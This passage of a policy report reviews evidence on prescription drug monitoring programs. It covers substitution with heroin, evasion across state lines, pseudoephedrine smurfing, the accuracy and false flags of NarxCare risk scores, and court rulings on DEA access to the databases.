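The death certificates show roughly this pattern: deaths involving the class of drugs that includes oxycodone and hydrocodone fell by 7.3 percent, deaths involving heroin or synthetic opioids such as fentanyl rose by 14 percent, and total opioid deaths did not change. The exact percentages are uncertain, and by conventional standard errors neither the fall nor the rise is clearly different from zero. Balestra and colleagues rely instead on randomization inference, which repeatedly reassigns the programs at random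 and checks how often chance produces an effect as large. Both changes pass that test.

Studies of must-check laws also find a shift to heroin. *Must-access prescription drug monitoring programs and the opioid overdose epidemic* (Kim, 2021) found that the laws increased heroin deaths, according to Balestra and colleagues. *Electronic prescription monitoring and the opioid epidemic* (Kc, Kim and Liu, 2022) compared changes in states that introduced the laws with changes in states that did not. Opioid prescriptions fell by 6.1 percent, while heroin deaths rose by 6.37 per million people a year, an increase of 50 percent. The increase was not statistically significant in states with less dependence on painkillers, less available heroin or better access to treatment. Treatment may therefore limit the harm, although dividing the states into smaller groups also makes an effect harder to detect.

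Mallatt (2018), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Prescriptions*, used crime records to look for signs that people had switched from prescription opioids to heroin. The programs reduced oxycodone shipments by 8 percent, mostly by reducing shipments of high-dose pills. Heroin crime rose by 49 to 89 percent in counties that had received more prescription opioids beforehand, where switching should be most common because more people would have been using the pills. Rhodes and colleagues, who included a 2017 version of the paper in their review, report no association between the programs and opioid-related crime overall, so the effect seems to be confined to some places.

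Another study, *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs, Opioid Abuse, and Crime*, found that the programs reduced total crime by 5 percent. Both findings could be right, because heroin offenses are a small part of all crime. Crime records also depend on what the police choose to pursue, so they measure heroin use less directly than deaths do.

### Other explanations for the heroin deaths

The reviews disagree about how common this shift was. Of the six studies of heroin deaths in Fink and colleagues' review, three found an increase after a PDMP began and three found a decrease that was not statistically significant. Rhodes and colleagues counted four studies and found no association in any of them after adjustment for other factors. The reviews differ largely because they counted different studies and different results. Rhodes and colleagues' data end in 2014, before fentanyl had spread through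 much of the country.

Like prescription monitoring, a new version of OxyContin, a popular brand of oxycodone, pushed people toward heroin. Its maker introduced the version, which was harder to crush and snort, in August 2010. Balestra and colleagues cite a study in which heroin deaths replaced prescription opioid deaths one for one after this change. The new pill reached every state at once, but it would have mattered most where many people misused OxyContin. If those states were also quicker to pass must-check laws, a comparison between states could make the laws appear responsible for deaths that the new pill caused.

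Heroin deaths were rising before the first broad must-check laws took effect in 2012. *Increases in Heroin Overdose Deaths*, which examined death records from 28 states, reports that they rose 45 percent nationally between 2010 and 2011. Between 2010 and 2012, states with larger increases in heroin death rates also tended to have larger increases, or smaller decreases, in prescription opioid death rates. If people had only been switching from one drug to the other, the two rates should have moved in opposite directions. This pattern doesn't rule out substitution, since both kinds of death could rise in a state with a growing number of addicted people even if some of them switched.

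Fentanyl makes the later studies even harder to interpret. It is about 100 times as potent as morphine, and dealers often mix it into heroin or sell it as heroin, so deaths can rise sharply even if the number of users stays the same. In *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*, Joshi, Jent and colleagues (2025) studied 1,340 counties from 2013 to 2020, when the number of states with must-check laws grew from two to 36. They estimate that the laws were followed by 11 percent more overdose deaths and 15 percent more opioid deaths than there would otherwise have been. Overdose deaths doubled nationally over the same period. The analysis adjusts for several other laws, local conditions and each county's own trend, but it includes no measure of fentanyl in the local drug supply.

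The estimated increase in opioid deaths was 14 percent for White people, 23 percent for Black people and 32 percent for Hispanic people. Deaths involving the main prescription opioids also rose by 11 percent for Black people and 14 percent for Hispanic people, which a switch from pills to heroin would not explain. Some of those who died may also have taken fentanyl, since a death certificate can list several drugs, or the laws may have coincided with something else that made overdoses more common in these groups.

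The estimates for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, are another reason for caution. In Joshi and colleagues' analysis, laws that made naloxone easier to obtain were followed by 5 percent more overdose deaths. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* (Lee, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) also found a large increase and suggests that people may take more risks when an antidote is available. A simpler possibility is that states passed naloxone laws as fentanyl arrived. If so, fentanyl could also distort the estimates for must-check laws, which many states adopted in the same years.

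Lee and colleagues examined six kinds of law together and found a more favorable result for must-check laws. Deaths from methadone and from natural opioids, the category that includes the main prescription painkillers, fell after states introduced these laws. The clearest increases in deaths from other drugs followed other kinds of law. Synthetic opioid deaths rose after states first gave doctors access to a PDMP, and heroin deaths rose after states introduced rules for pain clinics. But 22 states had adopted five of the six kinds of law by early 2018, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to separate the laws' effects.

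Some evidence of harm covers years before the main fentanyl wave. Cerda, Ponicki and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring relationships between proactive reporting state-level prescription drug monitoring programs*, linked monitoring to 29 percent more deaths from synthetic opioids from 2005 to 2009, and 22 percent more from 2010 to 2016. But this category also includes tramadol and prescribed fentanyl, so people may have switched from one prescription drug to another.

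Together, the studies make it likely that monitoring led some people to use heroin, especially in places where many had depended on prescription opioids. They do not establish how many people did so, or that the programs increased total deaths. The evidence that the programs reduced total deaths is no stronger.

### Buying across state lines

A patient could also keep using prescription opioids by visiting doctors in a state without a PDMP. Those doctors had no database to search, and the patient's home state might not receive a record of what they prescribed.

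Balestra and colleagues looked for this in the insurance claims, counting anyone with at least three prescribers in three months as a doctor shopper. After a state introduced a PDMP, the number of doctor shoppers who used only in-state prescribers fell by 16.5 percent. The number who used at least two out-of-state prescribers fell by about 24 percent if all the neighboring states had programs too, and by less if some did not. For example, the estimates imply a fall of about 15 percent if a tenth of a state's neighbors had no program.

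Balestra and colleagues conclude that there was substantial evasion across state borders, but their figures are less clear. The estimated effect of having neighbors without a PDMP is about as large for people who stayed within their own state, although it is too imprecise to be statistically significant. Crossing a border cannot explain that, so states with unmonitored neighbors may have differed in other ways.

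*Regulation attenuation* (Avilova, 2021) tested the same idea with counties. It divided counties with a PDMP into those whose neighbors were all monitored and those with at least one unmonitored neighbor, where patients could more easily avoid monitoring. It compared both groups with unmonitored counties that had no monitored neighbors. Once doctors could search the database, the amount of opioids dispensed and deaths from prescription opioids fell by similar amounts in both groups, so having an unmonitored neighbor did not noticeably weaken the programs.

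The two studies may not conflict, because they measure different things. Doctor shoppers received only a small share of the country's prescription opioids, so the total dispensed in a county would have changed little even if many of them had started crossing state lines.

Avilova also found that opioid sales and deaths fell in unmonitored counties next to monitored ones. This may be because many states require out-of-state pharmacies to report the drugs they mail to residents, which may have made those pharmacies more careful. If so, many earlier studies compared monitored states with places that monitoring had also affected, and would have underestimated its benefits. When Avilova ignored which counties were neighbors and compared all monitored counties with all unmonitored ones, the effect on sales and deaths was no longer statistically significant. Deaths from illicit opioids did not change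 in counties with PDMPs. Avilova suggests that some people switched to heroin while fewer people started using opioids, and that these effects canceled out.

States have since linked many of their databases through two hubs, PMP InterConnect and RxCheck, which let a doctor in one state search another state's records. The effect of these links on patients is largely unknown. Fink and colleagues found only one study of them, a doctoral dissertation, which reported fewer fatal overdoses in states that shared data. Kc and colleagues measured how strict must-check laws were by combining data sharing between states with legal enforcement and other features. They found that stricter laws reduced prescriptions but increased heroin deaths. The result does not separate the effect of sharing from the effects of the other features, but it suggests that stopping people from getting prescriptions in other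 states may lead more of them to buy from dealers.

### Cold medicine and hired buyers

The United States runs a stricter register for pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that people can also use to make methamphetamine. A 2006 federal law requires pharmacies to keep cold medicines containing it behind the counter, check each buyer's identification and record the sale. A person may buy no more than 3.6 grams in a day or 9 grams in 30 days. When pharmacies kept separate paper logs, a buyer who had reached the limit could buy more at another pharmacy.

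Electronic tracking closed that gap. The main system, the National Precursor Log Exchange, combines records from pharmacies in many states. The pharmacist enters the buyer's details before the sale, and the system adds up what that person has already bought elsewhere. If the new purchase would exceed the limit, the system sends the pharmacist an instruction to refuse it. This avoids several weaknesses of PDMPs, since the record is up to date and nobody has to remember to search it or guess whether the customer has a good reason.

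People who organized methamphetamine production responded by hiring others to buy for them, a practice known as smurfing. Each recruit buys no more than the legal limit and hands over the medicine for cash or drugs. Ten recruits can collect 90 grams in 30 days without the system blocking any of them. In general, m buyers with a limit of L grams each can obtain m × L grams, however many pharmacies have joined the register. A false identity document has the same effect, because the system treats it as another customer with a full allowance.

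In 2013, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, compared this approach with prescription-only rules. It found that the number of reported methamphetamine labs fell after the early sales restrictions but began to rise again after 2007. It attributed the rise mainly to smurfing and to a simpler production method that needs only a small amount of pseudoephedrine. Electronic tracking helped enforce the purchase limits and gave police useful leads, but it had not reduced the number of labs.

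Oregon began requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine in 2006, and Mississippi did in 2010. Reported labs fell in both states, and the Accountability Office concluded that the rule appeared to have contributed. Such a rule makes it much harder to hire buyers, because each one has to persuade a doctor to prescribe the drug as well as show identification. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from two states and Oregon's lab count was already falling before its rule took effect. The rule also applied to people who wanted pseudoephedrine for a cold. Both states dropped it in 2022.

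By then, small domestic labs had become much less important. Their number fell sharply during the 2010s, even in states that never required a prescription, as large producers in Mexico supplied cheap and very pure methamphetamine. Mexico had also restricted pseudoephedrine, and these producers switched to a method that uses other chemicals. Deaths involving methamphetamine rose even as the labs disappeared. Fewer labs still meant fewer fires and less toxic waste in people's homes, but the purchase limits no longer had much effect on the drug's availability. Balestra and colleagues cite research that found earlier disruptions to the methamphetamine supply also had largely temporary effects.

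### Three ways round a register

People got around these registers by switching to another product, going to a provider outside the system, or using another person's identity. Each method calls for a different response.

Adding more pharmacies to a prescription register or updating its records faster can do little about buyers who switch to another product such as heroin, because heroin dealers do not report their sales. But a doctor who finds a worrying record can offer treatment or reduce the dose gradually, which gives the patient less reason to look for a substitute.

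Gatekeepers outside the monitoring system are easier to deal with, at least in principle, because they can join it. States have largely done this by adopting PDMPs and linking them. How much this helps depends on how many people were using the gap and whether their remaining alternatives are more dangerous.

It is difficult to stop people from using others' identities, even when every pharmacy belongs to the register. Checking documents more carefully can expose a false name, but a hired buyer presents a genuine document and stays within the limit. Finding the organizer would require looking for connections between customers, such as several people who repeatedly buy at the same pharmacy within minutes of each other. That requires more information about everyone, and it would sometimes flag innocent customers, such as a family with colds. AI providers face a similar problem when a reseller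 opens many accounts under false names, although the reseller may not need to recruit anyone.

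## NarxCare: risk scores and patients wrongly flagged

NarxCare, software made by Bamboo Health, turns a patient's prescription records in a PDMP into three-digit scores. More than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use it, according to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions*. The company also runs the prescription databases of more than 40 states and territories, though not all of them use the scores.

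### How a prescription history becomes a score

The scores usually appear near the top of the clinician's screen, above a graph that shows each prescription as a colored bar (red for opioids, blue for sedatives and green for stimulants). Lists of the patient's prescriptions, prescribers and pharmacies appear further down. Bamboo Health's technical guide *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) also describes standard warnings for patients who have had more than five prescribers of controlled drugs in a year, more than four pharmacies in 90 days, or high opioid doses. States can set their own thresholds instead.

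Each patient has three Narx Scores, one each for opioids, sedatives and stimulants, which run from 000 to 999. The last digit is the number of active prescriptions for that type of drug. The first two digits show how the patient's history compares with those of other people in the same state's database, so the same history could receive different scores in different states.

To calculate them, the software counts prescribers, pharmacies, doses and days of overlapping prescriptions over the last 60 days, six months, one year and two years. It converts each count to a rough percentile, averages the four periods, and takes a weighted average of the results. Bamboo Health gives the example of a patient who used 15 prescribers and six pharmacies in a year:

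| Factor | Average percentile | Weight | Percentile × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 77 | 1 | 77 |
| Pharmacies | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| Opioid dose | 84 | 3 | 252 |
| Sedative dose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlapping days | 57 | 2 | 114 |
| Total | | 8 | 504 |

Dividing 504 by 8 gives 63, and the patient has two active opioid prescriptions, so the score is 632. Only about 1 percent of patients score 600 or more. Yet averaged over the year, this patient's opioids were equivalent to about 20 milligrams of morphine a day, less than a fifth of the average in McDonald and Carlson's extreme group. The dose ranks high because most people in the database receive very little. If the patient had the same doses but scored zero for prescribers, pharmacies and overlaps, the first two digits would be about 31, so about half of the score reflects how the patient obtained the drugs.

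A patient who takes a high dose from one doctor can have the same mid-range score as a patient who gets small amounts from many doctors. Bamboo Health therefore tells clinicians to look at the prescriptions behind the score. It also gives people who take only sedatives a small opioid score, to remind doctors that combining sedatives with opioids is dangerous. In one of its examples, a woman with no opioid prescriptions on record has an opioid score of 30.

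### The Overdose Risk Score

NarxCare's Overdose Risk Score also runs from 000 to 999, but it comes from a statistical model. Bamboo Health trained the model on the prescription records of more than 5,000 people in a Midwestern state who died of unintentional overdoses between 2013 and 2016, and about 500,000 patients of similar age and sex who did not. The model is a logistic regression, which has the form

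log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₉x₉

Here p is the estimated probability of death, each x is a fact about the patient's prescriptions, and each b determines how much that fact counts. Each of the nine facts is either a dose of opioids or sedatives or a number of prescribers or pharmacies, measured over a set period. The opioid dose in the past year counts most, at about 25 to 30 percent, followed by the number of pharmacies in the past two years.

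The technical guide lists the inputs in order of importance but does not give the values of b, so an outsider cannot calculate a patient's score. Bamboo Health says it tells its clients about the inputs and their weights. Patients cannot open their own NarxCare report, but they can ask their state for a copy of the underlying prescription records and request corrections.

In the training data, people with higher scores were more likely to have died. The odds of death were about 19 times as high for people who scored 600 to 699 as for those who scored below 200. But even among the 224 people who scored 800 or more, only 32 had died. The data also contained about one death for every 100 people, far more than an ordinary group of patients would.

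Bamboo Health nonetheless reports a positive predictive value of 75 percent. It also reports that the model flagged 57 percent of the people who died and 19 percent of those who did not. These three figures can all be true only if half of the people in the test had died. In a group where 1 percent had died, about 3 percent of flags would be correct at the same detection and false-positive rates.

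The model did much worse in another state, on records from 2017 to 2023 that included about 400 deaths. It flagged 63 percent of the people who died and 59 percent of those who did not, which is barely better than flagging people at random. More than half of the people who died had scores below 200. Bamboo Health points out that illicit opioids, which pharmacies do not report, had become a much larger cause of death by then. The company has since developed a new version that it says performs better.

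### The test against a questionnaire

The Narx Score for opioids has had a more useful independent test. Cochran, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Validation and threshold identification of a prescription drug monitoring program*, studied 1,523 adults picking up opioid prescriptions at 19 pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana. They compared each person's score with answers to the ASSIST, a World Health Organization questionnaire about drug use and the problems it causes. They then used machine learning to select the score thresholds that best matched the questionnaire's division between low risk and moderate or high risk. Thresholds chosen to fit one group may work less well for others.

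The score and the questionnaire rated the same 37 percent of participants as low risk and the same 32.3 percent as moderate or high risk. The score wrongly flagged another 17.2 percent, whom the questionnaire rated low risk (false positives), and missed the remaining 13.4 percent, whom the questionnaire rated moderate or high risk (false negatives). These are percentages of all participants, so they understate the error rates within each risk group. The score wrongly flagged nearly a third of the people rated low risk by the questionnaire (17.2 of 54.2 percent) and caught 71 percent of those rated moderate or high risk.

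About 65 percent of the flags were correct, but nearly half of the participants were at moderate or high risk according to the questionnaire. If the error rates stayed the same in groups with fewer people at risk, most flags would be wrong:

| People really at risk | Correct flags per 1,000 patients | Wrong flags per 1,000 patients | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% (as in the study) | 323 | 172 | 65% |
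| 20% | 141 | 254 | 36% |
| 5% | 35 | 301 | 10% |

The 20 percent figure is realistic for American pharmacies. Based on their earlier research, Cochran, Brown and colleagues (2024) say in *CTN-0138* that 20 to 40 percent of pharmacy opioid patients misuse their medication. The 5 percent figure is hypothetical, but a clinic that mostly treats people after surgery might well have a low rate.

Cochran and colleagues also report that the score was 86.5 percent accurate at providing "actionable data". That figure counts false positives as correct, on the grounds that these people had pain that deserved attention. The score matched the questionnaire for about 69 percent of participants. Counting a false positive as a success makes sense if the pharmacist responds by offering help with pain, but not if the pharmacist refuses to fill the prescription. Some of the supposed false positives may have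 been correct, because people may hide their drug use when answering the questionnaire.

Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Supports NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* (2022) fairly presents the results as evidence that the thresholds are useful for deciding whom to examine further. But the company's president also said in its announcement of the study that the study confirmed NarxCare's ability to help clinicians assess the risk of unintentional overdose death. Cochran and colleagues did not measure overdose deaths, and they tested a different score from the one designed to assess that risk.

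### False alarms when harm is rare

Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, has its own Opioid Risk Score, which draws on patients' medical records. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of Epic's risk of opioid abuse and overdose model*, tested it on 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems who had no diagnosis of opioid use disorder at the start. Only 2,362 of them (about 0.3%) received that diagnosis or had an overdose over the next 12 months.

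The score classified 2,665 patients as high risk, and 185 of them, or 7 percent, went on to have a diagnosis or overdose. It missed 2,177 of the 2,362 people who did, or 92 percent. Anson's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* gives 92.2 percent as the false-positive rate, but that is the share of cases the score missed, and 93 percent of the flags were wrong.

Epic's score wrongly flagged only 0.35 percent of the patients who had no diagnosis or overdose, a far lower rate than the Narx Score's in the pharmacies. Most of its flags were still wrong because only 0.3 percent of patients had either outcome. According to Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, Epic designed the score to allow about nine wrong flags for every correct one, which Hooker considers too many for clinical practice.

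Hooker and colleagues did not test NarxCare. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*. They used California's prescription database and a national set of private insurance claims to test their own versions of the Overdose Risk Score, built from the inputs that Bamboo Health has published. At best, 32 percent of flags were correct, and in some versions only 1 percent were.

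Wang and colleagues suggest that Bamboo Health may have used undisclosed inputs or methods, since none of their versions came near its reported 75 percent. The base rates explain much of the gap. In the researchers' simplest models, 2 percent of flags were correct in California and 20 percent in the insurance claims (tables titled *Comparison of NarxCare Baseline Predictive Features with Reconstructed Feature Sets*). The models had similar detection and false-positive rates, but about 1 percent of the Californians had the outcome being predicted, compared with about 10 percent of the insured patients. At those base rates, Bamboo Health's own detection and false-positive rates would make about 3 percent and 25 percent of flags correct.

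The comparison is imperfect because none of the models predicted overdose deaths. In California, Wang and colleagues had to use the start of addiction treatment as a substitute for addiction, and in the insurance claims they used diagnoses of opioid-related harm. They claim that nobody outside the company can check NarxCare's scores properly, but they do not claim that the scores are wrong.

### Who is wrongly flagged

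In Cochran and colleagues' study, people whom the score wrongly flagged tended to report worse health and more severe pain than other participants, and people with a disability had roughly three times the odds of being wrongly flagged. The people the score missed were more likely to have overdosed before or to use other drugs, neither of which appears in pharmacy records.

The scores use no diagnoses, so they don't account for why a patient needs so many prescriptions. Someone with cancer might receive opioids from an oncologist, a surgeon, a palliative care doctor, a hospital doctor, a family doctor and that doctor's vacation replacement. Six prescribers in a year are enough to trigger NarxCare's standard warning. A patient who lives hours from the hospital may also use more pharmacies, filling some prescriptions there and others near home.

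Bamboo Health recognizes the problem in one of its examples, a 36-year-old man with back pain who has seen 17 prescribers in a year and has an opioid score of 671. The company notes that he may attend a clinic where the doctors rotate, or depend on urgent care and emergency departments because he cannot get an appointment elsewhere. The records from Victoria showed that rotating doctors are a realistic explanation.

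People in treatment for opioid addiction can also receive scores that overstate their risk. Their treatment often includes buprenorphine, which is itself an opioid, and the Overdose Risk Score counts it toward the patient's total dose. A medicine meant to prevent an overdose can therefore raise the patient's score. Among the people who died in Bamboo Health's data, the share who had received such treatment was 7 percent in the original state and 23 percent in the later test. The company advises clinicians to check whether these drugs account for a high score.

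### What happens after a flag

In August 2022, Elizabeth Amirault was waiting for an MRI scan at a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana, before a hip replacement. When she told a nurse practitioner that she was in severe pain, he replied, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics," she recalled in KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*. Amirault has several painful conditions, including bone damage from poor blood supply. She had been refused the opioid Percocet before, but nobody had mentioned a score. She believes that her operations and many doctors counted against her.

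This is one patient's account, and the nurse practitioner may have had other reasons. But if the reason she remembers was his only one, he used the score against the company's guidance. Bamboo Health says that no information in NarxCare should be the sole justification for providing or refusing medication.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has warned that medical practices have dismissed patients because of PDMP data, which can leave their pain untreated. McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, also cite research in which some clinicians used the data to justify refusing treatment or discharging patients. They expect some clinicians to use the Overdose Risk Score in the same way, and add that a pharmacist who sees a misleadingly high score may decline to fill a doctor's prescription.

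KFF Health News notes that research has linked rapid dose changes to depression, anxiety and suicide, as well as withdrawal. Bev Schechtman, vice president of a patient advocacy group, told the outlet that some people who could not get their prescriptions had turned to illegal sources. Her evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the studies in which monitoring led some people to heroin, so a score meant to prevent overdoses could also cause some.

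No one knows how often this happens. McElfresh and colleagues found three public studies of the Overdose Risk Score, all of patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score predicted opioid-related problems to some extent, about as well as simpler lists of warning signs. None of the studies examined whether using the score changed prescribing, prevented overdoses or harmed patients.

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the US military, took a different approach with its own score, STORM. It specified that staff should use the score to select high-risk patients for a review of their care, and researchers tested that use in randomized trials. The STORM display also lists the reasons for a patient's risk and recommends ways to reduce it.

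Cochran and colleagues have designed a similar test for the Narx Score in 80 Ohio pharmacies. In half of them, a high score prompts the pharmacist to ask the patient the questionnaire's items on prescription opioids. Patients whose answers indicate low risk then answer questions about pain and can receive advice on managing it. Those at moderate risk have a short conversation about safer use, and the pharmacist puts those at high risk in touch with their regular doctor. The researchers plan to include about 6,600 patients and check after six months whether their scores have fallen. Most patients wrongly flagged would lose a few minutes. However, the researchers will measure success with the same score that triggers the alert, so a fall would not necessarily mean that patients were safer or in less pain.

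### Oliva's argument that the scores discriminate

Race is not an input to the scores, but Oliva (2022) argues in *Dosing Discrimination* that they probably still disadvantage some groups, because they count the consequences of poverty and illness as signs of misuse. For example, a patient without a regular doctor may have to see whoever is available and so end up with more prescribers. Women and Black patients with complex pain already have trouble getting treatment, and a high score gives a doubtful doctor another reason to refuse it.

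Oliva also doubts that doctors are free to ignore the scores. Must-check laws require doctors to check the database, and law enforcement agencies use the same records to look for doctors who prescribe too much. Prescribing to a patient with a high score therefore carries a professional risk that refusing usually does not. As a result, the software may influence decisions even if its maker calls it advisory.

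Parts of Oliva's case depend on disputed facts. She writes that NarxCare draws on criminal records, histories of sexual trauma, payment methods and the distance patients travel. Bamboo Health says NarxCare has never contained criminal records, sexual assault histories or electronic health records, and does not use payment method. None of these items is among the nine inputs in the 2023 guide, and neither is distance. The company once had a sister business that supplied criminal justice data, but that business was sold in 2021. But the scores do count prescribers and pharmacies, so Oliva's argument about patients with scattered care still applies.

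One way to test a risk score for discrimination is to check whether people with the same score later come to harm at about the same rate in each group. McElfresh and colleagues found no public analysis of this kind for NarxCare. For STORM, *Differences in adverse outcomes across race and ethnicity among veterans* (2023) examined 84,473 high-risk patients. Black patients were less likely than White patients with similar scores to have a recorded overdose or suicide-related event within six months. STORM may therefore overestimate the risk for Black patients, although the records might also miss more of their overdoses. NarxCare uses different data and may not have the same bias, but it could still be biased even though it leaves out race.

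Bamboo Health's main reply is that the scores inform a clinician's judgment and do not replace it. An older information sheet, *About NarxCare*, written under the company's previous name, Appriss Health, tells clinicians always to look at the actual prescriptions and discuss any concerns with the patient before changing treatment. But it also describes the Overdose Risk Score as corresponding to the patient's risk of overdose. The company now says the score does not predict overdoses and only shows how a patient's prescriptions resemble those of people who died.

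Bamboo Health's marketing has also been inconsistent. The company advertised "predictive risk scores" in its *Product Overview NarxCare* (2021). In another sheet with the same title, it told customers that they could base prescribing decisions partly on NarxCare's "objective insight into potential drug misuse". McElfresh and colleagues found user guides that recommended specific actions for different ranges of the Overdose Risk Score, while marketing materials described the score as a way to raise awareness. A clinician who refused a prescription because of a high score would have gone further than the company's warnings allowed, though the refusal would have been partly consistent with its advertising.

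### The petition to the Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Oliva argues that the FDA already has the authority to require evidence that NarxCare is safe and effective. In 2023, the Center for U.S. Policy, a nonprofit group, petitioned the agency to declare NarxCare a misbranded medical device and have it removed from the market. The group argued that the software influenced decisions about pain treatment and had deprived patients of medicines they might need, according to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023).

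The FDA rejected the petition on July 21, 2023. According to Anson, in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*, the agency said the request was "not within the scope" of its petition process. This procedural rejection did not settle whether NarxCare is a medical device or whether its scores are accurate.

FDA guidance appears to support the petitioners on the first of these points. Wang and colleagues note that the FDA considers software that calculates a risk score for a disease or condition to be a device that needs oversight. Software can be exempt if it only helps clinicians make decisions and lets them review the basis for its recommendations. Bamboo Health can point out that clinicians see all the prescriptions behind a score, but they cannot see exactly how the Overdose Risk Score weighs them. Wang and colleagues reported in 2026 that NarxCare was still in use and had not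 gone through the FDA's medical device review.

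## Police searches, court cases and breaches of prescription databases

Before states built PDMPs, an investigator who wanted to know which drugs a person took had to guess which pharmacies the person used and visit each one. Now an investigator can find out with a single PDMP search. This makes the databases useful to police as well as doctors, but also attractive to hackers.

### New York's central file

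The US Supreme Court considered an early version of these databases in *Whalen v. Roe* (1977). New York required doctors to write prescriptions for the most dangerous legal drugs on a three-part form. One copy went to the state health department, which entered the details, including the patient's name, address and age, in a computer. One aim was to stop patients from getting prescriptions from more than one doctor. Patients and doctors sued, arguing that the database violated a right to privacy under the Fourteenth Amendment, which protects personal liberty against state governments.

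The Court unanimously upheld the law, and the state's precautions were an important part of its reasoning. The department kept the forms in a vault for five years and then destroyed them. It locked away the computer tapes and ran the computer offline, so no terminal outside the computer room could read them. Only 17 employees had access to the files, and 24 investigators could look into cases of overdispensing. Anyone who deliberately revealed a patient's identity faced up to a year in prison.

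In the program's first 20 months, New York used the computerized data to investigate only two patients. A lower court struck down the requirement because the state could not show that it needed patients' names. The Supreme Court replied that states may experiment, and that legislators could end the program if it produced only "a mountain of useless information".

The justices did not decide what the Constitution would require if someone disclosed the records improperly, or if a state ran a similar system with weaker security. They also declined to apply the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, because the case did not involve a targeted intrusion during a criminal investigation. Justice William Brennan agreed with the outcome but warned that storing records centrally greatly increased the potential for abuse and might one day need limits.

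### Oregon's dispute with the Drug Enforcement Administration

Police normally need a warrant to search something in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. To get one, they must convince a judge that there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that enforces the drug laws, can instead issue an administrative subpoena, which demands records the agency considers relevant to an investigation and doesn't need a judge's approval first.

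Oregon tried to keep the stricter standard, under which its PDMP could release a patient's records to police only with a court order based on probable cause. The PDMP became fully operational in 2011, and its website told the public about this rule. In September 2012, the DEA subpoenaed the records of one patient and two doctors. Oregon refused and asked a federal court to decide whether it had to comply.

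The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) joined the case with four patients and a doctor. Two of the patients took testosterone as part of gender transition, and a third took medication for anxiety and post-traumatic stress. None of them was the patient named in the subpoena. Their prescriptions showed how much a list of drugs can reveal about someone not suspected of anything.

The federal district court sided with them in *Oregon Prescription Drug Monitoring Program v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration* (2014). Judge Ancer Haggerty held that patients expect doctors and pharmacists to see their records but can reasonably expect police not to have unrestricted access. He found that Oregon's law and public assurances made that expectation more reasonable, and he ruled that the DEA's subpoenas therefore violated the Fourth Amendment.

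Three years later, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision in *Oregon Prescription Drug Monitoring Program v. U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017). It did not rule on whether patients had a right to privacy in the records. It held that the patients and the doctor could not raise the issue because they had no evidence that the DEA was seeking their records. Their fear might be reasonable, but the law required a more immediate threat. The court also held that federal law overrode Oregon's requirement for a court order, because the requirement obstructed the subpoena power that Congress had given the DEA.

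Oregon could still contest a subpoena, which would force the DEA to ask a court to enforce it. But the DEA would have to show much less than it would to get a warrant. It would have to show that it had a lawful purpose, that the records were relevant, that it had described them adequately and that it had followed the proper procedures, but it would not have to show probable cause.

### The New Hampshire case and the third-party doctrine

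New Hampshire had a similar law, which also barred police from searching its database directly. In 2018, the DEA subpoenaed the program's manager, Michelle Ricco Jonas, for more than two years of one person's records. In *United States Department of Justice v. Michelle Ricco Jonas* (2022), the First Circuit did rule on privacy, holding that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the prescription records such a database contains.

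It relied partly on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this rule to bank records in 1976 and to dialed telephone numbers in 1979. By the same logic, a patient who hands a prescription to a pharmacist takes the risk that the pharmacist will pass the information to the government.

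Judge Haggerty had rejected this argument in Oregon. He considered prescriptions more personal than bank records and did not think patients shared them voluntarily with the state, because the law requires pharmacies to report them. A patient could avoid the database only by going without treatment or leaving Oregon. The First Circuit answered that people can hardly live without a bank account either, yet the Supreme Court had treated bank records as voluntarily shared.

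Ricco Jonas relied on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to the location records that phone companies collect. The Court's main reasons were that the records provided a detailed history of a person's movements and that a phone created them automatically, so its owner did not share them in any meaningful sense.

The decision did not settle the dispute over prescriptions because the Court kept the older rule for bank records and dialed numbers. Like location records, prescription records can reveal intimate facts, and people cannot easily avoid creating them. But they describe a narrower part of a person's life, and patients knowingly give their prescriptions to a pharmacist, much as customers give information to a bank. *Prescription-Drug Policing* (Oliva, 2020) argues that, after *Carpenter*, the Fourth Amendment may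 require the DEA to get a warrant for these records. The First Circuit thought they were closer to bank records, since police could at most use them to work out a patient's diagnosis or several possible ones.

The court gave little weight to the fact that the database combines records from many pharmacies. It reasoned that federal agents could already inspect each pharmacy's records without a warrant, and that the program "merely aggregates" them. It acknowledged that searching the database was easier and cheaper but did not regard this as a new power. Yet PDMPs exist to combine these records, and doctors would not need them if collecting the same information from separate pharmacies were nearly as easy.

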